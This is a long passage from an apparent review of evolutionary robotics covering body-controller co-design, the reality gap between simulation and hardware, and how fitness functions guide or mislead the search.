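The tetrahedron moved almost exactly as far as predicted. The other two moved only 38% and 27% of the predicted distance because their limbs slipped on the floor. The tetrahedron was the slowest of the three in simulation but by far the fastest in reality. Three robots are too few to say much about how well such designs transfer, although the slower two did move by the same mechanism as in simulation.

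Lipson and Pollack acknowledged that the robots and the task were simple compared with what teams of engineers produce. They also said they had chosen to leave out a "neonatal" stage, which would have let them select for brains able to learn to control their bodies. Instead, they scored each body with whatever controller it had inherited.

### Why a better body can lose

When a mutation changes a robot's body, the robot keeps a controller that evolved for its parent's body. Its score therefore reflects how well the new body works with the old controller, which may have little to do with how good the body is. Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2017) argue in *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* that co-design is so difficult because most changes to the body disrupt the control of movement and lower performance.

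In this made-up example of the effect, body A has short legs and body B has long ones. The numbers are speeds in centimetres per second.

| | Crude early controller | Controller tuned to A | Controller tuned to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body A | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Body B | 3 | 4 | 15 |

Body B is better than body A, since it can reach a score of 15 and A can reach only 10. If the mutation that lengthens the legs and turns A into B comes early, when the controller is crude, B scores 3 against A's 2 and survives. If it comes after evolution has tuned the controller to A, B scores 4 against A's 10, and selection discards it.

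A mutation that changed both the legs and the controller in the right way would solve the problem, but it would be very rare. If one offspring in 1,000 has the longer legs, one in 1,000 has the right change to the controller, and the two changes are independent, only one in a million has both. In practice the controller would probably need many changes, so the odds would be far worse.

Every improvement to the current body's controller raises the score that a new body has to beat, and usually makes the controller more specialised to the current body. So the search for bodies tends to stop early, often on a body that did well by chance in the first generations, while the search for controllers continues. Scores keep rising for a while, so this looks like ordinary progress.

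Cheney and colleagues tested a remedy they call morphological innovation protection. It temporarily reduces the selection pressure on robots whose bodies have recently changed, which gives evolution time to adapt the controller. In the example, suppose that improvements to B's controller raise its speed by 0.5 cm per second each generation. B starts at 4 cm per second and matches A after 12 generations. If protection lasts 15 generations, B reaches 11.5 and wins, but if it lasts 10, B reaches only 9 and still loses.

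Bad bodies get the same protection as good ones. Nobody can tell them apart at the start, so most of the protected trials go to robots that will lose. Longer protection gives slow starters time to catch up but uses more trials per body.

Cheney and colleagues found that, with protection, fitness kept improving for longer and runs with very different starting points converged on similar, highly fit bodies. This is good evidence for their explanation, because giving new bodies more time would not have helped if the early ones had been the best available. They described the technique as only the first of many steps toward co-design at scale.

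### Letting every body learn

A more thorough remedy is to train a controller from scratch for each new body before scoring it. An outer loop changes the bodies, and an inner loop, usually reinforcement learning, trains the controllers. In the example, selection would compare 15 with 10 and keep B.

*Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021) did this on a large scale in simulation. The robots had a spherical head and cylindrical limbs connected by motorised hinges. Mutations added or removed limbs, changed their length and density, or altered the joints. The researchers allowed only changes that kept the body's left and right sides symmetrical, which makes balancing easier to learn. This still left about 10^18 possible bodies with fewer than ten limbs.

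A run began with 576 different bodies, each of which learned to move by reinforcement learning. The computer then picked groups of four, took the fittest of each group as a parent, and trained a mutated copy of it. The child inherited the body plan but none of the learned control. The population always consisted of the 576 most recent robots, so even a good one eventually dropped out. Choosing parents from small groups helped keep several kinds of body in the population. No processor had to wait for a whole generation to finish learning, so the computers were rarely idle.

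Each body learned from 5 million interactions with its environment. An average run trained 4,000 bodies over about ten generations, for a total of 20 billion interactions, and took just under 16 hours on 1,152 processors. On a real robot that chose 20 actions per second, 5 million interactions would take nearly three days, and training 4,000 bodies one after another would take over 30 years.

Gupta and colleagues ran evolution in three environments: flat ground, terrain with random hills, steps and rubble, and the same terrain with a box to push to a target. Successful bodies evolved in all three, including some with two, three and four legs. Several that evolved with the box had pincer-like arms that reached forward and guided it.

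They then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new controllers for eight other tasks, such as climbing an incline, patrolling and moving a ball. In seven of the eight, the bodies that had evolved with rough terrain and a box did better than those from flat ground. The advantage was larger when the robots had only a fifth as much time to learn. So evolving in a varied environment produced bodies that were useful for tasks they hadn't been selected for. This generality was limited to the body, because each task still needed a controller trained from scratch.

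Later generations also learned faster than earlier ones. Biologists call this a Baldwin effect, after a conjecture more than a century old that ordinary selection can gradually make learned behaviour easier or even innate. Gupta and colleagues found that the evolved bodies were more stable and used less energy, and suggest that this made the bodies easier to control.

Scoring was still biased toward bodies that learned quickly, because it depended on the reward a body had reached after a fixed amount of learning. A body that learned slowly could lose even if it would eventually have done better. The inner loop reduces the mismatch between body and controller, but removes it completely only if every body has time to learn as well as it can.

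### The tasks that co-design failed

Before 2021, most groups working on co-design wrote their own simulations and tested their methods on a few easy tasks, such as walking on flat ground. *Evolution Gym* (Bhatia, Jackson and colleagues, 2022) introduced a shared benchmark of more than 30 tasks so that researchers could compare methods directly.

The robots are two-dimensional and soft. Each is a grid of squares, and each square is empty, rigid, soft, a horizontal actuator, or a vertical actuator. Actuators stretch and shrink in their given direction, from 0.6 to 1.6 times their resting length. Even a five-by-five grid allows 5^25, or about 3 × 10^17, arrangements, although some of these fall apart or contain no actuator.

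Bhatia and colleagues tested several ways of searching for bodies, always using reinforcement learning to train each body's controller. One was a simple genetic algorithm without crossover, in which each square of a surviving robot had a 10% chance of changing. Another was Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the scores so far and uses it to choose which bodies to test next.

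On easier tasks the evolved robots beat hand-designed ones, and they often came to resemble animals. But no method found a robot that could complete the hardest tasks. Bhatia and colleagues graded tasks by how well their methods performed, and of ten that they describe in detail, they rated these four as hard:

- crossing a pit of loose rigid blocks without sinking in
- sliding a beam along a row of separate floating platforms
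- catching a spinning object that falls from a random place high up
- lifting an object out of a hole

Three of the four involve handling an object, and in the fourth the ground moves when the robot steps on it. Walking on a flat surface is easier, since even a mediocre gait moves a robot some distance, as it did with AIBO. A robot that nearly lifts an object out of a hole may have little in common with one that succeeds.

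Cheney and colleagues' explanation, that a body inherits a controller suited to another body, cannot account for these failures, because every body in these experiments had a controller trained for it. The learning algorithm may have needed more time, or the rewards may have given it too little guidance. The search may also have tested too few bodies, since training a controller for each one limits the number. Bhatia and colleagues concluded that exploring so many possible designs would take more advanced algorithms.

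### One controller for ten million bodies

Luke Strgar and Sam Kriegman of Northwestern University wrote in *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining* (2025) that "surprisingly little tangible progress" had followed Sims's first creatures in three decades, despite exponential growth in computing power. They attributed this partly to the need to learn a new controller for every body, which usually left time for only a few thousand bodies.

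Gupta and colleagues were introducing a new method, which gave them a reason to criticize the old ones, and their robots, which push boxes over rubble, do go beyond anything Sims evolved. But a comparison with Sims's 1994 work supports their point about how much computing power is needed. Sims's three-hour run tested about 24,000 creatures on 32 processors, whereas Gupta and colleagues tested 4,000 bodies in up to 16 hours on 1,152 much faster processors. Most of the additional computing power went into learning rather than trying more bodies.

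Strgar and Kriegman proposed training one controller for all bodies before evolution starts, so that evolution can score a new body straight away. Their robots are soft structures made of cubes in a grid of 6 by 6 by 4, so a genotype is a list of 144 yes-or-no choices. The simulator models each robot as a lattice of point masses, which carry light sensors, and up to 1,648 springs, which act as muscles. The task is to cross uneven ground toward a light within four seconds.

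The controller is a neural network with about 621,000 adjustable numbers. It has an input for every sensor and an output for every spring that any body in the grid could have. When a body lacks some of these parts, the computer sets the corresponding signals to zero. The zeros also give the network indirect information about which body it is controlling.

Training depended on a differentiable simulation, in which the computer can calculate how a small change to any number in the network would change the robot's final distance from the light. The computer can therefore improve the network by following this gradient, without trying random actions. At each of 1,400 steps, it simulated 8,192 new random bodies, each with its own terrain and light, and adjusted the network to suit them on average. Training on all of these bodies, about 11.5 million, took 56 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 processors.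 At the start the robots did not move toward the light, and by the end they covered 70% of the distance on average.

Strgar and Kriegman then evolved bodies in three ways, two of which used this controller. In the first, they kept the controller fixed and evolved a population of 8,192 bodies by mutation and crossover. After 100 generations, which took 17 minutes, the robots performed almost as well as the task allowed.

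| | Bodies or creatures tested | Source of each controller | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims, 1994 | about 24,000 | inherited, with mutations | about 3 hours on 32 processors |
| Gupta and colleagues | 4,000 | learned from scratch by each body | under 16 hours on 1,152 processors |
| Strgar and Kriegman, unchanged controller | about 800,000 | one network shared by all | 17 minutes, after 56 minutes of pretraining |

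The simulations and computers differ too much for an exact comparison, and the pretraining used millions more bodies. Still, testing a body clearly takes far less computation when the controller is shared. Sharing also makes crossover useful, because the controller can usually move a body that combines two working ones. Early in the run, offspring from crossover survived more often than mutants.

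The second way was to skip the pretraining and let the controller learn while the bodies evolved. Performance rose to a similar level, but the population lost its diversity, and after 180 generations nearly all the robots were variations on one design. The likely reason is a feedback loop in which the shared controller learns most about the most common bodies, which then score better and become even more common. As in the old mismatch, an unusual body loses because the controller has learned to move other bodies, but here those bodies are competing with it, whereas before they were its parents.

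Diversity also collapsed in the runs where the pretrained controller stayed unchanged, as evolution filled the population with slightly altered copies of the bodies that suited that controller best. The third version also started with the pretrained controller, but the computer retrained it on the current population for 60 steps in every generation. Diversity then increased and the robots performed better, although the score did not reward diversity.

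The method is fast partly because the problem is restricted to one material, one kind of sensor, one kind of muscle and one task. Strgar and Kriegman also did not build any of the robots. They expected that manipulating objects or responding to several stimuli might need a more complicated network. The approach also needs a simulation that supplies gradients, and such a simulation is harder to make accurate when a robot is constantly hitting the ground. Random mutation and crossover still changed the bodies, but the controllers were trained only with gradients.

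*Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (2026) applies graph neural networks to the co-design of soft robots. These networks represent a body as a set of connected parts and perform the same calculation at each one, so they can handle bodies of different sizes without reserving an input for every possible part. *Co-Design Gym* (2026) is a benchmark for optimising bodies and controllers together. Some groups have also begun to use language models to propose robot designs.

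### The legged metamachines

Kriegman's laboratory also produced the co-designed robots that received the most attention in 2026. The basic module is two rods joined by a motorised sphere. It is 62 cm long when fully extended and can roll, turn and jump on its own. The team bolts several modules together to form what it calls a legged metamachine, in which a module may serve as a leg, a tail or part of a spine. Metamachines with three, four and five modules moved across sand, mud, grass and tree roots outdoors.

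In Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026), Kriegman calls the work "survival of the fittest" and a simulation of mutation and selection. The university says an evolutionary algorithm "bred" new designs by combining or mutating earlier ones. IFLScience repeated Kriegman's quotation, and Live Science's *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds* also credited an evolutionary algorithm and natural selection.

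The scientific paper, *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025), describes a different method. The team searched for bodies by Bayesian optimisation and trained the controllers by reinforcement learning. *PNAS* published the work in March 2026, and the version the team posted a week earlier, under the title used in the journal, still describes this method.

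Five modules can fit together in roughly 100 billion ways. To make this space easier to search, the team generated 500,000 random assemblies of two to five modules and trained a neural network to compress each assembly's description into eight numbers and rebuild the assembly from them. Every set of eight numbers then stood for a body, and small changes to the numbers usually produced a similar body.

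The search repeated the following steps:

1. A statistical model, based on the scores so far, predicts how well untested bodies will perform and how uncertain each prediction is.
2. The computer chooses a promising set of eight numbers and builds the corresponding body in simulation.
3. It tries 4,096 random starting poses, driving the motors with a simple rhythm, and keeps the best one.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a controller for this body.
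5. The average reward near the end of training becomes the body's score, and the computer updates the statistical model.

This procedure picks the next body to test by predicting what will work, with no breeding population or random mutation. Its variation is informed, though "survival of the fittest" might pass as a loose description because the procedure tests many candidates and favours the better ones. The metamachines are therefore evidence for co-design, but they provide little evidence about what blind variation can do.

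The phrase "billions of years of evolution" in the *Live Science* headline seems to refer to a different project. Northwestern University used it for the same laboratory's earlier algorithm, which designed a small robot that could only walk across a table. Designing a metamachine also takes longer than seconds, because every candidate body needs its own reinforcement learning run.

Kriegman also called the metamachines the first robots to "set foot outdoors" after evolving in a computer. The Lisbon boats had operated on open water in 2015 with controllers evolved in simulation, although people had designed their hulls.

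The search for bodies worked well. Yu and colleagues ran it 12 times, six times on the eight compressed numbers and six times on the full description of each assembly. The compressed version found significantly better bodies on average. All 12 runs found a body that outperformed a four-legged robot the team had designed by hand, though this was only one hand-made design and the comparison took place in simulation. The team also built three of the searched designs, which ranked the same by speed on a real floor as in simulation, unlike Lipson and Pollack's printed robots.

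People made some of the important choices. For the three-module robot, the team restricted the search to mostly symmetrical bodies with pairs of legs, as in animals. Whenever the robot detected that it had fallen, a separately trained controller took over for a fixed time to get it back up. The modules could have done their own computing, but in the experiments a remote computer calculated the motor commands and sent them over Wi-Fi.

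The university based its claim that the robots "never die" on damage tests of the hand-designed four-legged robot. Yu and colleagues first trained separate controllers for the intact robot and for versions with various limbs missing, then trained a single network to imitate them all. The network received no information about which modules were missing, so it had to infer this from how the robot responded to its commands. The team removed one hind limb, then both, and finally everything except a single module, cutting at places not included in the training. In each case the robot moved further forward with this network than with its original controller. Training the network for this kind of damage took about 360 million simulated steps and did not involve the search for bodies.

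## The reality gap: why robots evolved in simulation fail in the world

The metamachines ranked in the same order by speed on a real floor as in simulation, but two of Lipson and Pollack's three printed robots covered less than 40% of the predicted distance. Roboticists call this loss of performance the reality gap. It can affect any controller or body found in simulation, and it mattered a great deal to evolutionary robotics because hardware trials were slow.

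As Jakobi points out, every simulator leaves out some of the world and models the rest inaccurately, so even a hand-written controller may behave differently on a real robot. An evolutionary algorithm adds another problem, because a controller can get a high simulated score by benefiting from a mistake in the simulator.

### Why selection makes errors worse

Suppose the real scores of 1,000 controllers are normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The simulator adds a random error to each score, and these errors are also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. A controller picked at random would then score the same, on average, on a real robot as in the simulator.

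The controller with the highest simulated score will typically score about 96 in simulation but only 73 in reality, because half of its lead over the average is error. The top score usually belongs to a controller that is good and also has a large error in its favour. With a million controllers, the winner would score about 119 in simulation and 84 in reality. The bigger search still finds a better robot, but the gap between simulation and reality is about 50% larger.

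Real simulators can mislead evolution more than this because their errors are not spread evenly. A simulator may model ordinary walking quite well but push a robot hard whenever two of its parts overlap. Few random controllers would gain much from this error, but once one does, its offspring inherit the behaviour and selection favours those that get a bigger push. Nearly all of the winner's lead may then come from the error. Lipson and Pollack's printed robots are at least consistent with this, since the fastest in simulation lost the most when built.

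### Too little noise and too much

Adding noise to the simulator seems an obvious remedy because a controller can't rely on a detail that keeps changing. The Sussex group had suggested that adding more noise than was measured on a real robot might even help, by masking the simulator's inaccuracies. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995).

They built a careful simulation of the Khepera robot, fitting its equations to measurements of the real motors and sensors. They then evolved controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles in a small arena and driving toward a desk lamp. The simulator had no noise, noise at the level they had measured, or noise with double that standard deviation. Five runs for each combination made 30 in total. The researchers moved the evolved controllers to a real Khepera and gave each a mark out of 10 for how closely its behaviour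 matched the simulation. These are the average marks:

| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking the light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Doubled | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Five controllers per cell, scored by eye, are weak evidence for the exact numbers. Two of the failures are more informative because the researchers could work out what went wrong.

One controller that evolved in a simulation without noise went round the arena by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. It was blind on one side, but this never mattered in simulation because every turn was perfect. The real Khepera robot never responds in quite the same way twice, so it strayed from its circuit and hit things.

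One controller evolved with doubled noise headed for the lamp almost perfectly in simulation but was useless on the real robot, because it had come to depend on that noise. It used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were only just lit, and their signals were too weak to drive both wheels at once. In simulation, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings up, which sent the robot forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so the robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall behind it.

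### Simulating only what the behaviour needs

Jakobi concluded that the amount of noise mattered less than when it changed. The doubled noise was there in every trial, which made it as dependable as a wall. In 1997 he proposed what he called minimal simulations, which can be very crude as long as the right things vary between trials. Jakobi built them in three steps:

1. Choose the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the behaviour needs, and model them. Jakobi called these the base set.
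2. Find everything else in the simulation that a controller could exploit, and change it at random from trial to trial, so much that a controller relying on it will score badly in some trials.
3. Change the base set from trial to trial too, but only by enough to cover the probable errors in the model.

A controller that scores well in every trial must then rely on the base set alone and tolerate some inaccuracy in it. Jakobi considered a controller to have crossed the gap if it reliably did its task on the real robot, even if it moved differently than in simulation.

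He first tried this with a Khepera in a T-shaped maze. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on its left or right, and had to turn toward that side at the junction, so it needed some form of memory. The simulator took about 300 lines of code and didn't include a junction. When the robot had gone far enough down one straight corridor, the computer moved it to the middle of another, facing the wall.

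A robot at a real junction has the opening of the first corridor behind it, but the simulated robot had a solid wall there. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall unreliable. In some trials they were high, in some low, and in others completely random, so a controller did best by ignoring them. He also varied the corridor width between 13 and 23 cm and slightly varied how the wheels and sensors responded.

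Good controllers evolved in about 1,000 generations, which took four hours on a workstation and would have taken more than 17 months on a real robot. Jakobi tested one of them in 60 real trials, in corridors of three widths, and it turned the correct way every time. One corridor was 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

Jakobi then returned to the Sussex gantry, which had a slightly warped mirror, loose drive belts and rollers that slid instead of rolling. The task was to approach a triangle and not a square, this time under disco lights. In the simulation, camera pixels that pointed at the floor or ceiling gave random values, the corners of the shapes shifted, and the motors' response changed between trials. The best controller succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials, and one of the five failures happened while Jakobi was standing in front of the lights.

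Jakobi also replied to Mataric and Cliff's doubts about simulating complicated robots. He argued that the difficulty of simulation depends on which interactions with the environment a behaviour uses, not on how complex the behaviour is. A maze with ten junctions and ten lights would need a far more capable controller, but the same simple corridor model would be enough to simulate it.

An eight-legged robot with 16 motors was a harder test of this reply. A simulation of everything the robot might do would have to model what happens when its legs collide, or when its belly drags while its legs push in different directions. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi avoided this by making the simulation accurate only for successful walking, in which none of those things happen.

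Jakobi's rule for speed was physically unrealistic because even legs in the air affected the robot's movement. A leg moving backward added to the forward speed of its side of the body, and a leg moving forward subtracted from it. Each leg's movement was multiplied by a factor that was higher the closer the leg was to the ground. Suppose that, of the four legs on one side, two move backward by 0.1 and two move forward by 0.1 for the next step. If the legs moving backward are low, with a factor of 0.8, and the others are raised, with a factor of 0.2, the side moves forward by 2 × 0.1 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.12. If all four are equally low, the movements cancel and that side stays still. A controller that made the most of this rule would therefore keep its pushing legs down and lift the others, which is also how to walk on a real floor. Jakobi took points off for falling over or dragging the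 belly.

The controller had 177 evolvable numbers, and good controllers appeared after about 3,500 generations, or 14 hours of computing. Jakobi did not need to vary the simulation between trials. He reports that the real robot walked, turned away from obstacles and backed off when it bumped into something, but he gives no measurements of how well it did so. An early bug applied the penalty for instability more or less at random, but the controllers evolved with it still worked on the robot.

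In each case, Jakobi had to know in advance what a successful controller would depend on. That is fairly easy for a corridor, but he acknowledged that it may not be obvious for many robots and tasks. Minimal simulations also prevent evolution from using anything the designer has left out. And too much variation stops good controllers from evolving. When Jakobi used the new simulation to evolve the type of network that had solved the original triangle task, run after run failed, and he had to switch to a more capable type.

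### Using a few trials on the real robot

Other researchers mixed simulation with a small number of real trials. The simplest way is to evolve controllers in simulation and then continue for a few generations on the robot. Jakobi and colleagues mention an earlier Khepera experiment in which controllers evolved in simulation transferred badly but recovered after further evolution on the robot. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* suggests that such a hybrid may be the best compromise between speed and accuracy.

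In 2013 Koos, Mouret and Doncieux used real trials to learn where the simulator could be trusted. During evolution, they periodically ran one controller on the robot and measured how much its behaviour differed from the simulation. A statistical model then predicted the difference for untested controllers, assuming that those with similar simulated behaviour would transfer about equally well. Selection mainly favoured a high simulated score and a small predicted difference. A fast gait that exploited a simulator error could therefore lose to a slower one that was simulated accurately.

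This method, called the transferability approach, produced good controllers for a small wheeled robot and a four-legged walker with about ten experiments on each physical robot, whereas the 1994 corridor run had needed 8,000. It steers the search away from the simulator's mistakes but doesn't correct them. If the best gait on the real robot depends on something the simulator gets wrong, such as a foot that slides in a useful way, the method will probably miss it.

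In 2006, a team at Cornell University corrected the simulator. Their four-legged robot had eight motorised joints and began without a description of how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated 15 models of itself that might explain the readings. The computer then looked for the movement for which the 15 models' predictions differed most, because trying it would rule out more of them. After 16 such movements, the computer used the best model to search for a way to walk.

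The choice of movements mattered. In 30 experiments, this procedure found the right arrangement of parts 13 times, compared with 7 and 8 times for two versions that used random movements. All three versions used 16 real movements and roughly 250,000 simulated ones. Because even the best version was wrong more than half the time, the team picked the experiment whose final models agreed most with each other, a rough guide to accuracy. They then used the chosen model to produce 30 gaits and ran each on the real robot. The distances didn't match the predictions closely, but the robot generally moved forward, which it didn't do with random gaits.

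Next, the team removed the lower part of one leg. After another 16 movements, the robot could estimate the leg's new length to within about 2 cm on average and work out a new gait. The team allowed only the limb lengths to change in the models here, which made the problem much easier. Still, adapting to damage by physical trial and error usually took hundreds or thousands of tests. The robot needed far fewer because the computer chose each movement by predicting what it would reveal.

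### A circuit evolved without a simulator

Evolving on real hardware removes the simulator but does not solve the whole problem. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved an electronic circuit on a chip made of small cells that software can rewire. He ran every trial on the chip itself.

Thompson's circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but he didn't provide one. He allowed only 100 cells, each of which reacts within a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves in the tones. The genotype was 1,800 bits that set the function and wiring of each cell. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks with a population of 50 and five seconds per trial, the circuit appeared to work perfectly.

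Thompson then held the output of one cell after another constant and found that only 32 mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. He thought they were probably influencing their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Designers of digital circuits prevent or ignore such effects, but the fitness function did not penalise circuits for using them.

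The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked over the range of about 10°C that the laboratory went through during the run, but made mistakes when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the final population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Thompson did not try a second chip in this study, but he expected small differences between chips to cause trouble.

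Evolution ran without a simulator here, but its result still depended on the particular chip and the temperature of the room. An evolved design can depend on anything that stays the same throughout its trials, whether a programmer's mistake or a real physical effect, and may fail when that thing changes. AIBO's gaits carried the same risk, since testing on hardware shows only that a result works on that hardware under those conditions.

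As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This is the same idea as Jakobi's, except that the variation comes from real objects. He hoped evolution would then find a general solution more easily than one specialised to all ten chips at once.

### Domain randomisation

Robot learning researchers now use a similar technique called domain randomisation, a name that came into wide use around 2017. Before training, an engineer lists the quantities the simulator may have wrong, such as friction, part weights, motor strength and the delay before a command takes effect, and gives each a range. The computer draws new values from these ranges for each trial. If the controller uses a camera, the computer may also vary the colours, textures and lighting.

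Let θ be one set of values, p the distribution from which the computer draws them, and R(π, θ) the score of controller π in that version of the simulator. Training then looks for the controller with the highest average score:

J(π) = E[R(π, θ)], with θ drawn from p

If the ranges are wide enough, the real world should be close to one of the versions the controller has already handled. The controller that performs best on average may be cautious, since it has to cope with slippery floors as well as rough ones. A network with some memory can do better by using the robot's first movements to infer what kind of world it is in. The metamachines' damage controller did something similar when it inferred which limbs were missing.

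Jakobi's steps 2 and 3 have the same purpose as domain randomisation, and his T-maze score was an average over ten randomised trials. The two methods differ mainly in scale and in how much the designer has to understand. Jakobi worked out by hand what a controller should use and what it should ignore. Domain randomisation usually starts with a fairly complete physics simulator, varies many of its settings at once, and relies on extensive training to produce a controller that can handle the variation.

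Reinforcement learning needs this help too because, like evolution, it looks for whatever raises the simulated score and so can exploit a simulator's mistakes. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI trained controllers in simulation for a human-like robot hand, which had to turn a block to one requested position after another. On the real hand, the controller trained with randomisation reached a median of 13 positions in a row, compared with zero for one trained without it. In simulation, the controller trained with randomisation had reached a median of 50, the most the test allowed, so randomisation narrowed the reality gap but did not close it.

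### How much the gap explains

The reality gap clearly held evolved robots back by pushing researchers toward tasks they could simulate well or toward months of trials on hardware. But it can't be the whole reason learned controllers later went further, because they had to cross the same gap. The formula for J(π) applies whether mutation or a gradient changes the controller. Evolutionary roboticists also had the main remedy, varying the simulation, early on, yet they still produced few general-purpose robots. Jakobi's controllers worked reliably on real robots in the 1990s, and the Lisbon team later used similar variation for its boats.

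Randomising the simulation was arguably harder for evolution to use than for reinforcement learning, because it makes scores less reliable and evolution has little else to guide it. Suppose one controller is really 2 points better than another, but each controller's score varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 10. If each gets *n* trials, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 10 × √(2/*n*). Reducing that to 1 point, half the true difference, takes 200 trials per controller, or 800 if randomisation doubles the standard deviation. Reinforcement learning also suffers from noisier rewards, but it gets more information from each trial.

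This is a serious objection, and Jakobi's failed runs on the triangle task support it. He wrote that there would always be a limit to how much randomness evolution could cope with. A general task needs a lot of variation even in a perfect simulator, because the objects and places differ. So the gap probably did hinder evolution more than it hindered reinforcement learning, but mainly because evolution needed more trials to cope with the same amount of variation.

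## Fitness functions: how the score guides, stalls or misleads the search

Extra trials make a fitness score more reliable, but that only helps if the score ranks candidates in a useful order. By the late 2000s, some researchers thought the difficulty of writing a good formula for the score was holding the field back more than the reality gap was. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, surveyed the formulas researchers had used, mostly with real robots. They thought the field had answered many early worries about hardware and simulation, but that nobody had worked out how to select for truly complex behaviour.

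### How much the designer already knows

The survey sorts fitness functions into seven classes, according to how much the designer has to know about the solution in advance.

| Class | Knowledge required | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | very high | producing the same outputs as a set of examples |
| Behavioural | high | acting in ways the designer expects to help, such as turning when a front sensor is active |
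| Functional incremental | moderate to high | a simple ability at first, then harder ones as the formula changes |
| Tailored | moderate | a mixture of helpful-looking actions and progress on the task |
| Environmental incremental | moderate | the same result throughout, in surroundings that get harder |
| Competitive | very low to moderate | doing better than other evolving robots |
| Aggregate | very low | completing the task by any means |

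The formula for Khepera's corridor was behavioural because it rewarded speed, straight driving and distance from the walls, but did not count laps. Lipson and Pollack's printed robots had an aggregate score because it measured the distance moved, and moving was the whole task.

Nelson and colleagues thought aggregate scores, which measure only success at the task, were the better choice in the long run. They argued that with a detailed formula, evolution mostly refines a strategy that a person already had in mind. With an aggregate score, it can find strategies that nobody has thought of, and the approach might eventually work for tasks that people don't know how to do.

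A detailed formula can also be wrong, giving low scores to good strategies. *Evolutionary Robots* (Floreano and Urzelai, 2000) describes an experiment in which a predator robot evolved to catch a prey robot. The predator scored more the sooner it touched the prey, and the prey scored more the longer it stayed untouched. An earlier simulation by other researchers had instead scored predators for staying close to the prey. The predators evolved in the later experiment all did badly when re-scored by distance. The prey could drive faster than they could, so instead of chasing it, the successful predators waited by a wall or attacked only when it was moving past in a certain direction.

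Floreano and Urzelai add that nobody can derive a fitness function from a description of the desired behaviour. People usually write one from experience, try it and adjust it, although some groups now have language models write it. For each new term, someone has to choose a weight, and the term can create more places where the search gets stuck. Floreano and Urzelai still thought that writing a suitable fitness function was much easier than writing the controller.

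### No signal and the wrong signal

Aggregate scores have the opposite weakness. They may give the first generation nothing to improve on. Suppose a robot starts in a room, 2 metres from a goal on the other side of a wall. The only door is 1 metre behind the robot, and from there a 5-metre passage leads round to the goal. The table shows three things the computer could measure at the end of a trial.

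| Where the robot ends up | Reached the goal? | Straight-line distance to the goal | Route still to drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | no | 2 m | 6 m |
| Against the wall nearest the goal | no | 0.5 m | 7.5 m |
| At the door | no | 3 m | 5 m |
| At the goal | yes | 0 m | 0 m |

If the score is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, the first three robots all get 0. When all the early candidates score equally badly, the computer chooses parents at random until a candidate succeeds. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem. If one random controller in 10,000 would reach the goal, a population of 100 has about a 1% chance of containing one.

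Now suppose the score rewards robots for ending up close to the goal, measured in a straight line. The scores differ from the start, so selection can act immediately, but it favors the wrong robots. The robot against the wall outscores the robot at the door, even though the robot at the door has less of the route left. This is called deception, where following higher fitness leads away from the best solution. Deception can be worse than having no signal, because selection removes the robots that have found the door.

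A score based on the distance left along the shortest route through the maze avoids both problems, but someone has to map the maze and work out that route first. Evolution then only has to find a controller that can drive the route.

The survey shows that by 2008, researchers had successfully used aggregate scores, or formulas with little more built in, to evolve controllers for each of the field's common tasks on real robots. But these tasks were simple: moving, avoiding obstacles, going to a target, or doing two of these at once. The most complex behaviours anyone had evolved combined three or four simpler ones.

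In their survey, Nelson and colleagues concluded that the fitness function often sets the limit on what evolution can achieve. This is plausible, but there was little direct evidence for it. One study had compared four fitness formulas for a box-pushing task and found that all four worked reasonably well. Nelson and colleagues also note that researchers probably left most of their failures unpublished, so it is hard to tell which kinds of formula fail most often.

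### Stages, subtasks and a person watching

One way round the bootstrap problem is to start with an easier task. In a simulation that Nelson and colleagues describe, a robot with a gripper had to find a peg, pick it up and drop it outside the arena. The score depended only on how quickly the robot finished, which would have been useless for a random controller. So the researchers split the run into three stages:

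1. For 100 generations, the robot started with the peg already in its gripper and only had to drive to the edge and let go.
2. For the next 400, the peg stood directly in front of the gripper.
3. For the last 100, the robot started from a random position.

The best controllers could do the whole task by the end. The formula never changed, but the researchers needed to know roughly how a robot would solve the problem to choose the stages.

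*An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks* (Matteini, 2018) gives two more examples. When Gomez and Miikkulainen evolved a predator against fast prey from the start, its fitness stalled at a low level. They then used eight tasks of increasing difficulty, beginning with prey that stood still. Fitness dropped at each change of task and then recovered, and the predator eventually did well against the original prey. When Josh Bongard evolved legged robots to approach a light, the direct method took about 30 hours of computing, but it took less than 10 hours when the robots started without legs and acquired them during the run.

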